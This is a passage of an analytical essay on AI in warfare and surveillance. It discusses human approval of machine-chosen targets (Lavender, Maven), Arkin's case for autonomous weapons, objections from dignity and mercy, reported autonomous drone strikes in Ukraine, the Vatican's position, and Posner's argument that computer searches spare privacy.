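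Thomas Simpson imagines an extreme case in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*. A gun must hit 1,000 targets within five seconds, and it fires only while an operator holds down a button. The operator is in the loop, and she approves a shot every five thousandths of a second. Simpson thinks it highly dubious that she is responsible for those shots, and says an army would be exploiting her if it held her liable for a mistake.

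The third case is the most disputed. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Israel reportedly used a system called Lavender to search phone data from Gaza for patterns that it associated with Hamas members. An opinion article on the website Formosa Deportiva quotes an intelligence officer who spent 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". According to the article, about 10 per cent of the people marked for killing did not belong to Hamas's military wing. If an officer approved 60 names a day at these rates, the work would take 20 minutes and about six of the names would be wrong. In 20 seconds, an officer could read a summary and catch a glaring mistake, but couldn't find out whether, for example, a man had bought his phone second-hand from a fighter.

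The Israeli army disputes this account. In 2024 it denied using an AI system to identify terrorists, described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said analysts must examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports of approval within seconds were probably wrong, citing a December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence commanders required before acting on its output.

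If that is right, the commanders who set the threshold made an important part of the decision, but it would not show that anyone judged the individual cases. To find out, investigators would need records of how long officers spent on each name, what they looked at and how many names they rejected.

### A thousand targets in a day

US Central Command claimed that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their 2026 campaign against Iran, according to Homeland Security Newswire. That is an average of about one target every 86 seconds. AI-assisted systems helped the forces keep up that pace.

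The 86-second figure is the average interval between strikes, not the time someone had to consider each target. If 50 teams worked in parallel, each had 72 minutes per target. Planners may also have picked many of the targets, such as air bases and radar sites, months before the war and reviewed them without time pressure. But a missile launcher that appeared that afternoon may have received much less than 86 seconds of review.

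Staff numbers are a better clue. The Maven Smart System is American software that combines data from many sources and helps to identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that before the war, an army corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell that had relied on more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many of those 2,000 presumably spent their days passing on and collating reports, which software can do well. But when fewer people handle each target, one of them is less likely to know that the building has become a school.

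### Advice that a commander cannot follow

A commander may have plenty of time and information and still be unable to judge a machine's advice. Simpson calls the source of this problem *unpredictable brilliance*. In 2016 a program called AlphaGo played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game shocked the expert commentators, and the program calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. Later commentary suggested that the move won the game.

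Simpson expects military software to propose plans of the same kind. It might recommend that a commander send tanks into a town, although tanks are vulnerable there and the accepted practice is to send infantry. The system may have calculated that few enemy infantry are nearby and that tanks can take a vital bridge before the enemy finishes its defences, but she may not be able to see those calculations. She can reject the advice and defend her choice by the usual principles, but then she gives up the advantage the army bought the system for. If she follows the advice, she risks her soldiers' lives for reasons she doesn't know.

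Simpson argues that a commander can judge the machine's recommendation only by the system's general reliability. Once the commander has confirmed that the system suits the situation, and the army knows that the system achieves better results than commanders do, she has a duty to comply. Responsibility then moves mainly to the people who authorised and regulate the system, and the commander deserves neither blame if the plan fails nor praise if it works.

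Arithmetic supports deferring to the system, up to a point. Suppose the system picks the better of two plans 80 per cent of the time, the commander does so 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 38 cases out of 100, and the system will be right in 24 of those. On these figures, she should generally follow its recommendation even when it surprises her.

But this assumes that somebody has measured those percentages in conditions like the ones she faces. A later version of AlphaGo learned from 4.9 million games against itself, all with fixed rules and an undisputed winner, but an army has no such record of wars. Simpson accepts that training cannot fully reproduce a real enemy, who keeps adapting, so the question of whether to trust the machine will recur.

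The commander also has more grounds for judging a recommendation than Simpson allows. She may have information that the system lacks, for instance that the bridge collapsed an hour ago, and then its average record is no guide to whether this recommendation is right. She can also judge what a plan will do without understanding why it should work, as when she can see on the map that it involves shelling a street full of families.

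The problem is much harder when a plan endangers civilians, because the laws of war forbid an attack if the expected harm to them would be excessive compared with the military advantage. When a system's advice is unpredictably brilliant, the person approving it can estimate the harm herself but must rely on the system's assessment of the advantage. A benefit she cannot see becomes a weaker justification as the plan endangers more people.

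A commander should probably accept surprising advice from a system with a good record when the main question is how to win, but demand reasons she can follow before approving advice that would put many civilians at risk. She would still be making a real decision, though a smaller one than commanders used to make.

A commander who regularly defers to a machine may also become worse at deciding. In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who teach at the US Army's staff school, warn of this *moral deskilling*. They draw on Aristotle, who thought that people acquire practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and choose well, by exercising it. Ringquist and Thompson think repeated deference can weaken a commander's judgement even if the machine's advice is accurate, but they also say that someone who routinely ignores useful tools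 lacks prudence.

This argument is philosophical and includes no measurement of the effect. It is plausible because researchers have found that heavy automation degrades other skills. The effect would do the most damage on the rare day when an excellent system is badly wrong. The commander supervising it matters most then, but she may not have made such a judgement by herself for years.

### When approval is a decision

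For an approval to be a decision about the case in hand, at least four conditions seem necessary:

- *Time*. The officer needs long enough to look at the evidence and change her mind. A few seconds may be enough for a missile heading straight at her ship, because there is little to weigh. A name on a list may need hours.
- *Independent evidence*. She needs something to check the recommendation against, such as footage or a second source. Reading the same output twice is not a check.
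- *Authority to refuse*. She must be able to say no without a superior's permission, and the system must not fire merely because she has said nothing.
- *No penalty for refusing*. If approval takes one keystroke and refusal means an hour of paperwork and an interview with the colonel, she will learn to approve.

An officer might have all four and still approve everything because she is tired or likes the system. One common proposal is to make people form their own view before they see the machine's. Holbrook and colleagues suggest this, noting that measures to make people think harder reduced overtrust in a study of planning healthy meals. But their participants did answer before the robot, and they usually switched to its answer when it differed from theirs. Forming a view first probably helps only if people have some evidence to support it.

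Some people reject a machine's output under great pressure, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did with a false missile warning in 1983, but an army shouldn't rely on finding such people. It can test whether its officers are really deciding. Airports insert images of weapons into luggage scans to see whether staff notice them. An army could similarly add recommendations it knows to be wrong, with no weapon connected, and count how many its officers reject. An officer who approves nearly all of them is not making decisions. A low rejection rate on real targets proves less, because an almost perfect system would also produce one.

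### Human judgement without the machine

A sceptic could reply that hardly any officer has ever met these conditions. Generals have long signed plans that their staff wrote and that they barely read themselves. People without machines are also hurried and biased. Holbrook's participants misremembered about three targets in ten before the robot gave any opinion. The article on Lavender quotes an Israeli soldier who said he trusted "a statistical mechanism" far more than a comrade whose friend had just been killed.

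Much of this is right, and it is a good answer to anyone who compares a real machine with an ideal commander. If a machine makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaces, that is a strong reason to use it. But the reply doesn't show that the person who approves the machine's list is deciding anything. At most it shows that whether the person decides matters less than critics think.

A machine does not necessarily remove the bias either. People choose the data it learns from and how much suspicion is enough to mark someone for death. If a grieving commander sets that threshold too low, the error affects every name on the list, not just the one man a grieving soldier might misjudge.

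The general may check a target no more carefully than the officer who has 20 seconds per name, but someone on the general's staff has looked at the evidence and chosen that target. When a machine produces the list, the officer who approves it may be the only person with a chance to judge whether each name belongs there.

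## Is it wrong to let a machine choose whom to kill, even if it makes fewer mistakes?

If an officer with 20 seconds for each name adds almost nothing, an army might do better to leave her out and let an accurate machine attack by itself. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known case for this in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He thought that machines, though imperfect, could eventually obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do, partly because soldiers often fail to obey them.

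### Why a machine might fight more lawfully

Arkin starts from the reasons soldiers commit crimes. A soldier at a checkpoint who sees a car approaching fast may shoot because he fears that waiting will kill him. An army can accept losing a robot, so the robot can hold its fire until somebody shoots at it. It also will not avenge a dead friend. Arkin adds that people under stress tend to explain away information that contradicts what they expect. He thinks this is partly why the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner.

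In a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq, which Arkin cites, about one in ten admitted to mistreating civilians, and those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so. The survey can't show that anger was the cause, because people who had seen heavy combat were also more likely to mistreat civilians.

Arkin proposed to build restraint into the machine with a component he called an *ethical governor*. It checks each attack that other parts of the software propose against rules taken from the laws of war and the mission's orders, and blocks any attack that would break a rule. Engineers can easily write a rule against firing at hospitals, but it is much harder to make a machine recognise that a school with mattresses on the floor is being used as a hospital.

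If such a machine worked, a commander might have a duty to use it. The laws of war require attackers to take all feasible precautions in their choice of weapons to keep civilian deaths to a minimum. Suppose an autonomous weapon would kill two bystanders while destroying a missile launcher, and a piloted aircraft would kill five. A commander who sends the aircraft needs a reason she could give to the relatives of the three additional people killed.

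In *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, written evidence to a British parliamentary committee, Enemark calls this reasoning intuitively appealing but wants moral decisions left to people. He argues that even if machines did less harm in each attack, they could do more overall if they fought too fast for people to follow and wars escalated as a result. He also objects to judging machines against fallible humans, because if soldiers behaved worse in future, machines could too and still pass. An army could avoid that problem by fixing a standard in advance, or by demanding the lowest risk that the technology allows, as Simpson and Müller do. The risk of escalation is harder to address, because no test of a single weapon would reveal it.

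Some people go further than Arkin. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, an investigation for *The New York Times*, reports that some experts want to make AI compulsory in future weapons, because shells and unguided bombs cannot detect what they will hit. This is a good reason to put cameras in bombs, but a weaker reason to replace a soldier who can also see the target.

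### What counts as fewer mistakes

A machine can make fewer mistakes than soldiers do and still kill more civilians. Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass through a valley, 100 of them military. Soldiers miss 20 of the military vehicles and attack 9 civilian ones, making 29 mistakes. A machine misses one military vehicle and attacks 18 civilian ones, making 19 mistakes. Its manufacturer could truthfully advertise it as more accurate, even though it attacked twice as many civilian vehicles.

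A useful comparison would therefore count the two kinds of error separately, show people and machines the same scenes with the same information, and include an enemy trying to fool both. The public debate mostly lacks such figures. The experiments by Holbrook and colleagues and by Horowitz and Kahn don't supply them, because the machine's advice was random.

Kramer writes that self-targeting drones can hunt for objects with greater precision than a human pilot, while opponents say they may be more prone to mistakes. The article gives no error rate for drones or pilots. Claims about precision don't fill the gap, because Arkin's argument depends on whether the drone should have attacked its target, and a drone that flies exactly into the centre of an ambulance is still precise.

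Arkin is thus best read as claiming that armies should use a machine that endangers fewer civilians if engineers can build one. Several philosophers and lawyers reject even this conditional claim.

### Human dignity

The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that people have a right not to be killed arbitrarily, and that a killing is arbitrary unless a human has considered whether it is justified. He compared this with a court, where we want a person to judge the case even if a computer would reach the same verdict. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations' investigator of unlawful killings, conceded in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council that robots would not act out of panic or revenge. But he thought that a human has to decide to use lethal force and take moral responsibility for each life lost, and he called on states to suspend work on such weapons.

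Artillery is a problem for this view because a gunner who shells a crossroads doesn't know who is standing there, so nobody considers the particular people she kills. Asaro and Heyns could answer that somebody considered the crossroads, expected people to die there and judged their deaths justified. But an officer who sends a loitering munition to attack tanks in a valley has done that too. If considering the attack as a whole is enough for the gunner, it should be enough for the officer. Requiring individual attention to each victim would mean that most of the killing in modern wars has violated human dignity, whether or not computers were involved.

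Anti-personnel mines are easier to deal with, because people who defend the dignity argument can simply condemn them. Most states have already banned them.

A soldier who feels nothing when he kills can still recognise that his target is a person with a life of his own, and judge whether there is enough reason to end it. If dignity requires only that, the people he kills have no more complaint than those killed by any other soldier. But if it requires him to feel the weight of what he is doing, then he fails to meet the requirement, as the machine does, and perhaps so does an ordinary pilot on her hundredth mission.

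One version of the dignity argument concerns how the attacker sees the victim. A system that selects a man to be killed because of the pattern of his phone calls treats him as a set of measurements. That does seem degrading, but an analyst who checked the same phone records by hand would be treating him the same way. The objection is to killing people because they fit a profile, which armies can do without AI.

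Dignity probably matters most when a state picks out an individual. A man on a target list has a claim to know that a person looked at his own case, much as a defendant does, whereas a tank crew in battle has never had such a claim against the other side. The dignity argument is therefore stronger against a system like Lavender, as its critics describe it, than against a munition that searches for tanks.

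The people whose dignity is at stake may care more about their safety. If a civilian would face a 3 per cent risk of death from soldiers but a 2 per cent risk from machines, they have an obvious reason to prefer the machines. Asaro could reply that some ways of treating people are wrong even if those people would accept them in exchange for safety. That may be true, but he would then have to justify the extra deaths.

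### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser (2015) argue in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* that even a machine that always hit the right targets could not do so *because* they were the right targets. They compare it to a sociopath who joins the army and keeps every rule of war but is completely unmoved by the harm he does. They think we would be right to object to sending him into battle, and that we should object to the machine for the same reason.

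So they accept that their argument also counts against the soldier who feels nothing, though it is not clear that they should. Suppose a mercenary fights only for money, in a just war, and never harms anyone he is not entitled to harm. We may think badly of him, but an enemy soldier he shoots has hardly suffered a greater wrong than one shot by an idealist fighting beside him. Armies have never made much effort to find out why their recruits obey the rules. The mercenary's reasons seem to matter more to how we judge him than to whether he should have fired.

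The argument applies less strongly to artillery and mines. Nobody expects a shell to have reasons, because the gunner has reasons for firing it. Purves and his colleagues think an autonomous weapon is different because it makes a decision that a person would otherwise have made for reasons. This is the functional claim again, and it means that the objection applies only to weapons that make decisions. An army could then avoid the objection by replacing a weapon that tells soldiers from farmers with a minefield, which doesn't. Mines may be wrong on other grounds, but if an objection to machine killing makes the minefield more acceptable, it probably leaves out something important.

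Enemark argues that a camera can detect an object with the size and shape of a rifle, but moral discrimination also involves judging who is carrying it and why. He thinks proportionality requires judgement too, because there is no common unit for comparing a human life with a military objective. Suppose a shepherd is carrying the rifle to guard his goats. If a machine without contextual judgement would shoot him, the objection is that the machine is unreliable, because it makes a mistake that a person might have avoided. If it would reliably spare him, the only remaining objection is that it does so without understanding, which is the argument about reasons.

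### The power to spare

Soldiers sometimes choose not to kill people they are entitled to kill. George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, had a clear chance to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell didn't fire, because the man no longer looked to him like a fascist but like a fellow creature.

In *Ethics and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), the political theorist Alex Leveringhaus argues that a human being who is about to kill can always choose not to, even when no law requires restraint. Once an army has launched an autonomous weapon programmed to attack a certain kind of target, nobody can relent when it is about to strike. Enemark likewise describes a loss of moral opportunity, since people who do less of the fighting have fewer chances to show compassion. Soldiers who can refuse to fire also restrain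 their own rulers, which matters most when a government turns its forces on its citizens.

This argument clearly condemns mines, which may kill years after anyone could have changed their mind. It is less clear whether it condemns artillery. Both a gunner and an officer launching a loitering munition can decline to fire, and neither can relent once the weapon has gone. The main difference is how long the weapon is beyond anyone's control. A shell lands within a minute or so, while a munition may circle for hours, during which the enemy may start to retreat or something else may happen that would have led a person to hold fire. On this view, releasing a weapon for six hours would be worse than releasing it for six minutes, and the wrong would largely disappear if someone kept watching and could call it back.

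The argument has an odd implication for the soldier who feels nothing, who is able to spare people but never will. If only the ability matters, he is acceptable, though it is hard to see how his ability helps anyone. If some people must actually survive, engineers could program a weapon to spare one lawful target in a hundred at random, but few people would call that mercy. Leveringhaus must mean that there is value in one person being moved by another, which a quota of survivors cannot provide.

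That value is real, but the freedom that let Orwell lower his rifle also lets other soldiers murder prisoners, and Arkin's machine would do neither. An army that chose human soldiers for their occasional mercy would also have to accept their occasional crimes. The mercy benefits enemy fighters, who were lawful targets, while many of the crimes harm civilians.

### The soldiers that critics imagine

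The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller criticises this whole group of arguments in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He argues that the critics compare machines with an idealised fighter who sees the battlefield accurately, reasons well and controls his fear and anger. He draws on decades of psychological research to argue that actual soldiers misperceive things under stress, look for evidence of what they already believe, and come to see the enemy as less than human.

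The criticism is strongest against claims about what people will do. Anyone who says that autonomous weapons will be more brutal because machines lack compassion needs to show that compassion often affects what soldiers do in combat. The criticism also weakens the dignity argument, because if soldiers rarely reflect on the person they are about to kill, replacing them with machines removes less reflection than Heyns supposed.

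Leveringhaus has a better reply than the others, because his argument only requires that soldiers be *able* to spare people, which even bad soldiers are. Asaro could say that societies don't abolish judges, even though judges often fall short of the impartiality expected of courts. But if Arkin is right about the machines, an army that insists on human judgement while it waits for its soldiers to improve will kill more civilians.

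Critics can also apply Heller's method to Arkin's argument. His robot, which waits calmly at the checkpoint and understands what it sees, is also idealised, and nobody has had to rely on it in a war. Actual armies use whatever expendable machines they can build quickly.

### The Vatican's position

In *Message of the Holy Father Leo XIV for the 59th World Day of Peace*, Leo XIV (2025) accused the people who lead governments and armies of avoiding responsibility more and more as they let machines settle who lives and who dies, decisions he described as "delegated". He called this a destructive betrayal of the principles of humanism that protect every civilisation. He presumably put "delegated" in quotation marks because he does not think leaders can really get rid of the responsibility. Günther Anders had made much the same accusation about MacArthur and the Electric Brain.

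The pope turned the criticism into a rule in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical, which the Vatican released in May 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) quotes his statement that "the decision to use lethal force cannot be delegated to opaque or automated processes". The decision must stay under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control". PBS's *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto* reports that the encyclical calls it "not permissible" to entrust irreversible lethal decisions to AI systems.

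The words "opaque or automated" mean that the rule applies even to accurate and intelligible machines. Engineers might one day make a targeting system that explains itself perfectly, but it would still be automated. How the rule applies to the officer who sends a munition into the valley is less certain. She would say she controls the weapon because she chose the place, the time and the kind of target, but it is unclear from the sentence whether that amounts to effective control of the decision to kill.

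The encyclical also says that "no algorithm can make war morally acceptable", a statement repeated in a Vatican department's announcement, the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Theme of the Message for World Day of Peace 2027* (2026). According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Pope's Mandate on AI Is a Moral Safeguard for Our Times*, Leo takes this view because he fears that autonomous weapons lower the threshold for violence and reduce victims to data points. The article also notes that few people would deny such technology to Ukraine, which is fighting off an invasion. Arkin could accept the statement about algorithms. An unjust war stays unjust however cleanly an army fights it, but that doesn't settle which weapons a country should use to defend itself.

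### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone called Molniya hit a wall near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and exploded, killing three civilians. They were Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old university student, and two men. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* names the men as Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

According to the drone experts and Ukrainian officers Kramer interviewed, people had programmed the drone to fly to that particular petrol station, loaded pictures of the terrain so that it could navigate by landmarks, and trained its software to recognise certain objects. Near the station, the software was supposed to choose the exact target, most likely propane tanks, but the drone never reached them.

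Much of this is inference. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), an exiled Russian news outlet's summary of the investigation, lists the grounds for it, including the Nvidia minicomputer, the missing antenna and the drone's flight in a group of about six that transmitted no radio signals. Ukrainian officials said the computer's contents were not encrypted and that the code showed which targets the drone had learned to attack. But the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. The reporters photographed computers from two other drones, which had failed to explode.

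A missing antenna doesn't prove that a drone chose its own target, because the drone could have followed a fixed route. A version of Kramer's article in Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă”* makes this point, but adds that a drone on a fixed route would not need an Nvidia chip. The chip is only partial evidence of target selection, since a drone that steers by comparing camera images with stored pictures might need one just to navigate. The best evidence is therefore the code, and we depend for our knowledge of it on officials of a country at war with Russia, who may well be right. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst in Washington, called this the first documented case of a self-targeting Russian drone killing civilians, but in Rzeczpospolita's account her judgement depends on the findings being correct.

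The people Kramer quotes disagree about what the drone was. The city's air defence commander, Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, said that machines "are making decisions to strike". Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert in Kharkiv, called it "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". Both descriptions could be accurate if people picked the place and the software chose among the objects there.

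Even if the drone did select its own target, that target was a gas tank, not Tetiana Bubynets, and the drone crashed. People had chosen the petrol station, as Sparrow notes, and that choice put her in danger. Local officials say that Russia has repeatedly aimed these drones at pumps and propane tanks, for reasons that remain unclear. With more accurate software, the drone would have hit the propane and might have killed more people. An error rate measures how often a weapon misses what its users want to hit, so a low one is good only when they want to hit the right targets. Arkin's governor might have blocked the attack, but only if the drone's builders had given it a rule against attacking petrol stations.

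### The ten Ukrainian drones

The Ukrainian case is closer to a machine choosing whom to kill, but the evidence for it is weaker. The report comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs a Ukrainian drone company. In June 2026 he told *New Scientist* about a test of ten "Terminator" drones two years earlier near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. According to his account in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), the drones flew to an area at the front that people had chosen, searched it for targets and attacked whatever they found. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. Nobody could watch the camera feeds or call the drones back.

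Piloted drones later inspected the area and found what Kokhanovskyy described as "a couple of soldiers, one truck". The claim that the ten drones had killed these soldiers was inferred from what the pilots saw afterwards, on a front where both sides were killing people by other means. Channel 24's Ukrainian report *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів* notes that nobody has published footage of the attack or any other direct proof. Kokhanovskyy also has an interest in the matter. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), which adds the caveat "if true", says that Ukraine's rules currently prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage and that he wants them changed.

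Ukraine has since tested other drones that choose their own targets, against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Digital Trends reports that the country's former defence minister said those tests killed no civilians, though this claim too comes from only one side of the war.

If Kokhanovskyy's account is true, the drones probably killed lawful targets. But a weapon that attacks everything it detects would also have attacked a surrendering soldier, a medic or a villager who had stayed behind. The laws of war protect all of them, so the order could be lawful only if the people who gave it had very good reason to believe that no such people were in the area.

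The test also provides almost no evidence about error rates. UNIAN's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових*, a news agency report, notes that it is unclear how well the drones chose targets compared with human pilots. Of the ten drones, a few apparently hit a truck and about two soldiers. The others may have hit the same targets, something else, or nothing, and because they sent back no video, even the army that launched them may not know. Armies often want autonomous weapons because the enemy jams their radio links, and a weapon used for that reason is likely to leave a poor record of its mistakes.

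### If the machine were flawless

Suppose engineers built a weapon that never mistook a civilian for a fighter, always recognised surrender and never did more harm to bystanders than the law allows. Anyone who objected only because machines confuse tractors with tanks would have no reason left to oppose it. Enemark's objection to the Harpy, that it apparently cannot call off its attack on a radar if people unexpectedly come close, would not apply to this weapon either.

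However accurate such weapons became, people could still object that they would make wars more frequent or faster. This objection applies to anything that makes fighting easier for one side, including remotely piloted drones. It would fail if governments didn't actually fight more often as a result.

Only a strict rule that a person must judge each killing would bar the flawless weapon no matter how many lives it saved. The encyclical seems to contain such a rule, as does the demanding form of the dignity argument, but anyone who accepts that form must also condemn most artillery. The arguments about right reasons and mercy also apply to every machine that chooses whom to kill, however accurate, but saving lives can outweigh them. They might justify keeping a soldier in the decision even if that slightly raised the risk to civilians, but it is hard to believe that they could justify hundreds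 of additional deaths.

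## What changes when machines decide whom to watch and whom to detain?

A government that lets machines choose whom to watch can claim that this protects privacy, because officials don't have to read everyone's messages if a computer searches them. An army can argue similarly that letting machines choose its targets will kill fewer innocent people. An American judge made the privacy claim long before current AI systems existed, and his version is still the clearest.

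### A search that nobody reads

In December 2005, Americans learned that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, had been monitoring citizens inside the United States without following the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the law that governs such surveillance. Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, defended programmes of this kind in his *Washington Post* article *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis* (2005).

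Posner argued that there is far too much data for people to read, so computers first search it for names, phone numbers and other details that may have intelligence value. In his view, this search cannot invade anyone's privacy because a computer "is not a sentient being", and it protects privacy by keeping most messages from reaching an officer. He thought the only valid reason to stop officers from reading the few messages the computer picks out was the fear that they would use them to blackmail or intimidate the administration's political enemies. He considered that danger remote because the American government leaks so much.

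The New York Review of Books pointed out that, under this reasoning, Posner would have found it constitutional for computers to screen every phone call and email in the country for suspicious patterns of words.

The argument has some force. An email filter scans every message for junk, but few users feel that somebody has been reading their email. If an agency is going to search millions of messages for a bomb plot, a computer seems less intrusive than a roomful of analysts, one of whom might recognise a neighbour's name.

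By 2014 Posner's case for surveillance no longer depended on having a computer, rather than a person, read the messages. The Intercept (2014) reported him as saying that the NSA should have "carte blanche" to collect what it wants, because privacy deserves very little weight against national security. That reasoning would allow officers to read the messages too. His 2005 argument is more interesting, because it could persuade people who value privacy highly.

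### When an agency has "collected" a message

For decades, American defence agencies worked under a rule that resembled Posner's. The Department of Defense's *DoD 5240.1-R* (1982) regulated intelligence about "United States persons", mainly citizens and permanent residents. It treated information as "collected" only when an employee had received it for use in the course of official duties. Electronically acquired data counted as collected only after being processed "into intelligible form". A training text published by The Intercept (2014) described collection as "gathering, plus" an act that showed an intention to use or keep the information.

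Under this definition, an agency could store a woman's phone calls and truthfully say that it had not collected them. The safeguards for collected information did not apply until an employee took an interest in her.

In August 2016, the Department of Defense changed its definition of collection. According to its *Fact Sheet* (2016), agencies now collect information "upon receipt", so the safeguards apply even before anyone has looked at it. But agencies also gained more time to decide what to keep. The old rules allowed them 90 days after collection. Now they may hold information about Americans for up to five years while they evaluate it if they gathered it intentionally, and for up to 25 years if they picked it up incidentally while targeting someone abroad. Nextgov's *Privacy Guidebook for Eavesdropping on Americans Draws Flack* (2016) quotes Robyn Greene, a policy lawyer, who complained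 that the manual was "making kosher" incidental collection on a very wide scale.

Both definitions only determine when an agency's own rules begin to apply, so neither settles what invades privacy. But the revision does count against Posner in one respect, because a department that had good reasons to like his view concluded that safeguards should apply before a person reads the material. It reached that conclusion only for United States persons, so either definition does little for a shopkeeper in Kabul whose calls are searched by the same computers.

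### Whether a machine can find something out

The Canadian legal scholar Ian Kerr attacked Posner's premise directly in *Schrödinger’s Robot* (2019). He treats privacy as a relation between a person, a fact about her, and someone else who might learn it. She has privacy about the fact as long as the other party doesn't know it. She loses more privacy as others learn more about her, or as more of them learn the same thing. Someone can also diminish her privacy by having a well-founded belief about her, even without being certain.

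This account does not require the other party to be conscious, so Kerr asks whether a machine can have well-founded beliefs. One of his examples is a woman whose shopping trolley contains cocoa-butter lotion, a large bag, zinc and magnesium supplements and a bright blue rug. A shop assistant might work out that she is pregnant, and the American chain Target used an algorithm that drew such conclusions. Kerr relies on *reliabilism*, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. On this theory, a cat can know a bird when it sees one without being able to give a reason.

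The theory seems too broad, since it implies that a thermometer knows the temperature. Kerr responds with stricter versions, which require a knower to have the relevant concepts and to know what would support a belief. He thinks some robots qualify, such as Xavier, which Carnegie Mellon University built in the 1990s. Xavier estimated its own position from uncertain sensor readings and revised the estimate as it moved. A talking doll that merely records a child does not qualify, so in Kerr's view it doesn't diminish her privacy until it passes the recording to something more sophisticated.

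Kerr probably claims more than he needs here. It is hard to say whether Xavier really had the concept of a corridor, but a system can harm people by classifying them even if it has no beliefs in any deep sense. If a shop's program classifies a woman as pregnant, and an employer's program then rejects her job application because of it, she is as badly off as if a manager had found out and rejected her.

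Kerr says only that machines can *diminish* privacy. Whether they violate it depends on what happens next, and he worries most about machines that act on their conclusions without human involvement. His account covers only true facts, so it leaves out some of the people with the most to complain about. If a program wrongly marks a man as a terrorist, he has not lost his privacy about being a terrorist, because he isn't one. His complaint is that the program judged him and that its judgment was wrong.

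### Why Posner needs the machine to be a tool

Some people object to being watched because they hate the thought of a stranger knowing about their illness or their affair, and a computer that understands nothing may spare them that. But people also fear that whoever is watching will judge them and act on that judgment. A program that reads a man's messages, scores him as a probable extremist and adds him to a list has already done that harm. If an officer had done the same, the man would object to the officer's suspicion at least as much as to the reading.

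Posner's argument works best when the computer only reduces the amount that people have to read. An officer still has to judge whether the messages mean anything, and the computer is like a sorting machine in a post office. Crooked Timber's *Posner forgets himself* (2005), an early reply, granted that computers "can't really do anything by themselves". That was a fair description of a search for phone numbers, but not of a system whose output decides whose phone the agency taps, which passenger may not fly or whose door soldiers break down. Posner would still be right that computers feel nothing, but this no longer protects anybody, because their output has these consequences anyway.

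So his view depends on the functional claim being false, and if the claim is true, his view has an awkward legal consequence. In a passage that Young (2006) quotes, he says that if a program picked out a conversation and an officer wanted to scrutinise it, the officer "would come up against FISA's limitations". The protection therefore begins when a person wants to look. If an agency let the program act on its own results, no officer would want to look and the protection would never begin, so the people whose cases received the least human attention would also have the fewest rights.

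Posner's defenders could reply that the agency would still be responsible, because a tool's search is the search of whoever uses it. That seems right, but it would also mean that the agency has searched everybody's messages. Posner seems to need the computer to be a mere tool, so that it judges nobody, but also separate from the agency, so that the agency hasn't looked.

A search can also change how people behave even if nobody reads the results. A student who knows that certain words will put her on a list has a reason to avoid them, whether a clerk or a program compiles the list.

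### A thousand threats among ten million people

All this would matter less if the lists were nearly always right. Suppose a security service screens 10 million people, of whom 1,000 are real threats. Its test flags 99 per cent of the threats and clears 99 per cent of everyone else.

| | People | Flagged | Cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 1,000 | 990 | 10 |
| Everyone else | 9,999,000 | 99,990 | 9,899,010 |
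| Total | 10,000,000 | 100,980 | 9,899,020 |

Of the 100,980 people the test flags, only 990, or roughly 1 in 100, are real threats. An officer who concluded that a flagged person was 99 per cent likely to be a threat would overestimate the likelihood about a hundredfold. Threats are so rare that the 1 per cent of other people whom the test wrongly flags outnumber them by about a hundred to one.

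For half of the flags to be correct, the service would have to reduce its false alarms from 1 harmless person in 100 to about 1 in 10,000. A second test could help. If it were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first's, both tests would flag about 980 threats and 1,000 harmless people. But a second program that uses the same phone records will tend to repeat the first one's mistakes. Officers could look at different evidence, such as where a man works and whom he meets, but at an hour per name, the list would take 56 of them a year.

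How bad this is depends on what the service does with the list. A flag raises the probability that someone is a threat from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100, which may well justify checking whether a suspicious phone number belongs to a pizzeria. It is a much weaker reason to listen to someone's calls for a year. It cannot justify detention, because the service would lock up 99,990 harmless people to hold 990 dangerous ones.

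Posner would add that harmless people may have useful information. His 2005 article gives the example of a terrorist's unwitting neighbours. That could justify questioning the neighbours, but it would not justify detaining them.

### Predicting which prisoners are dangerous

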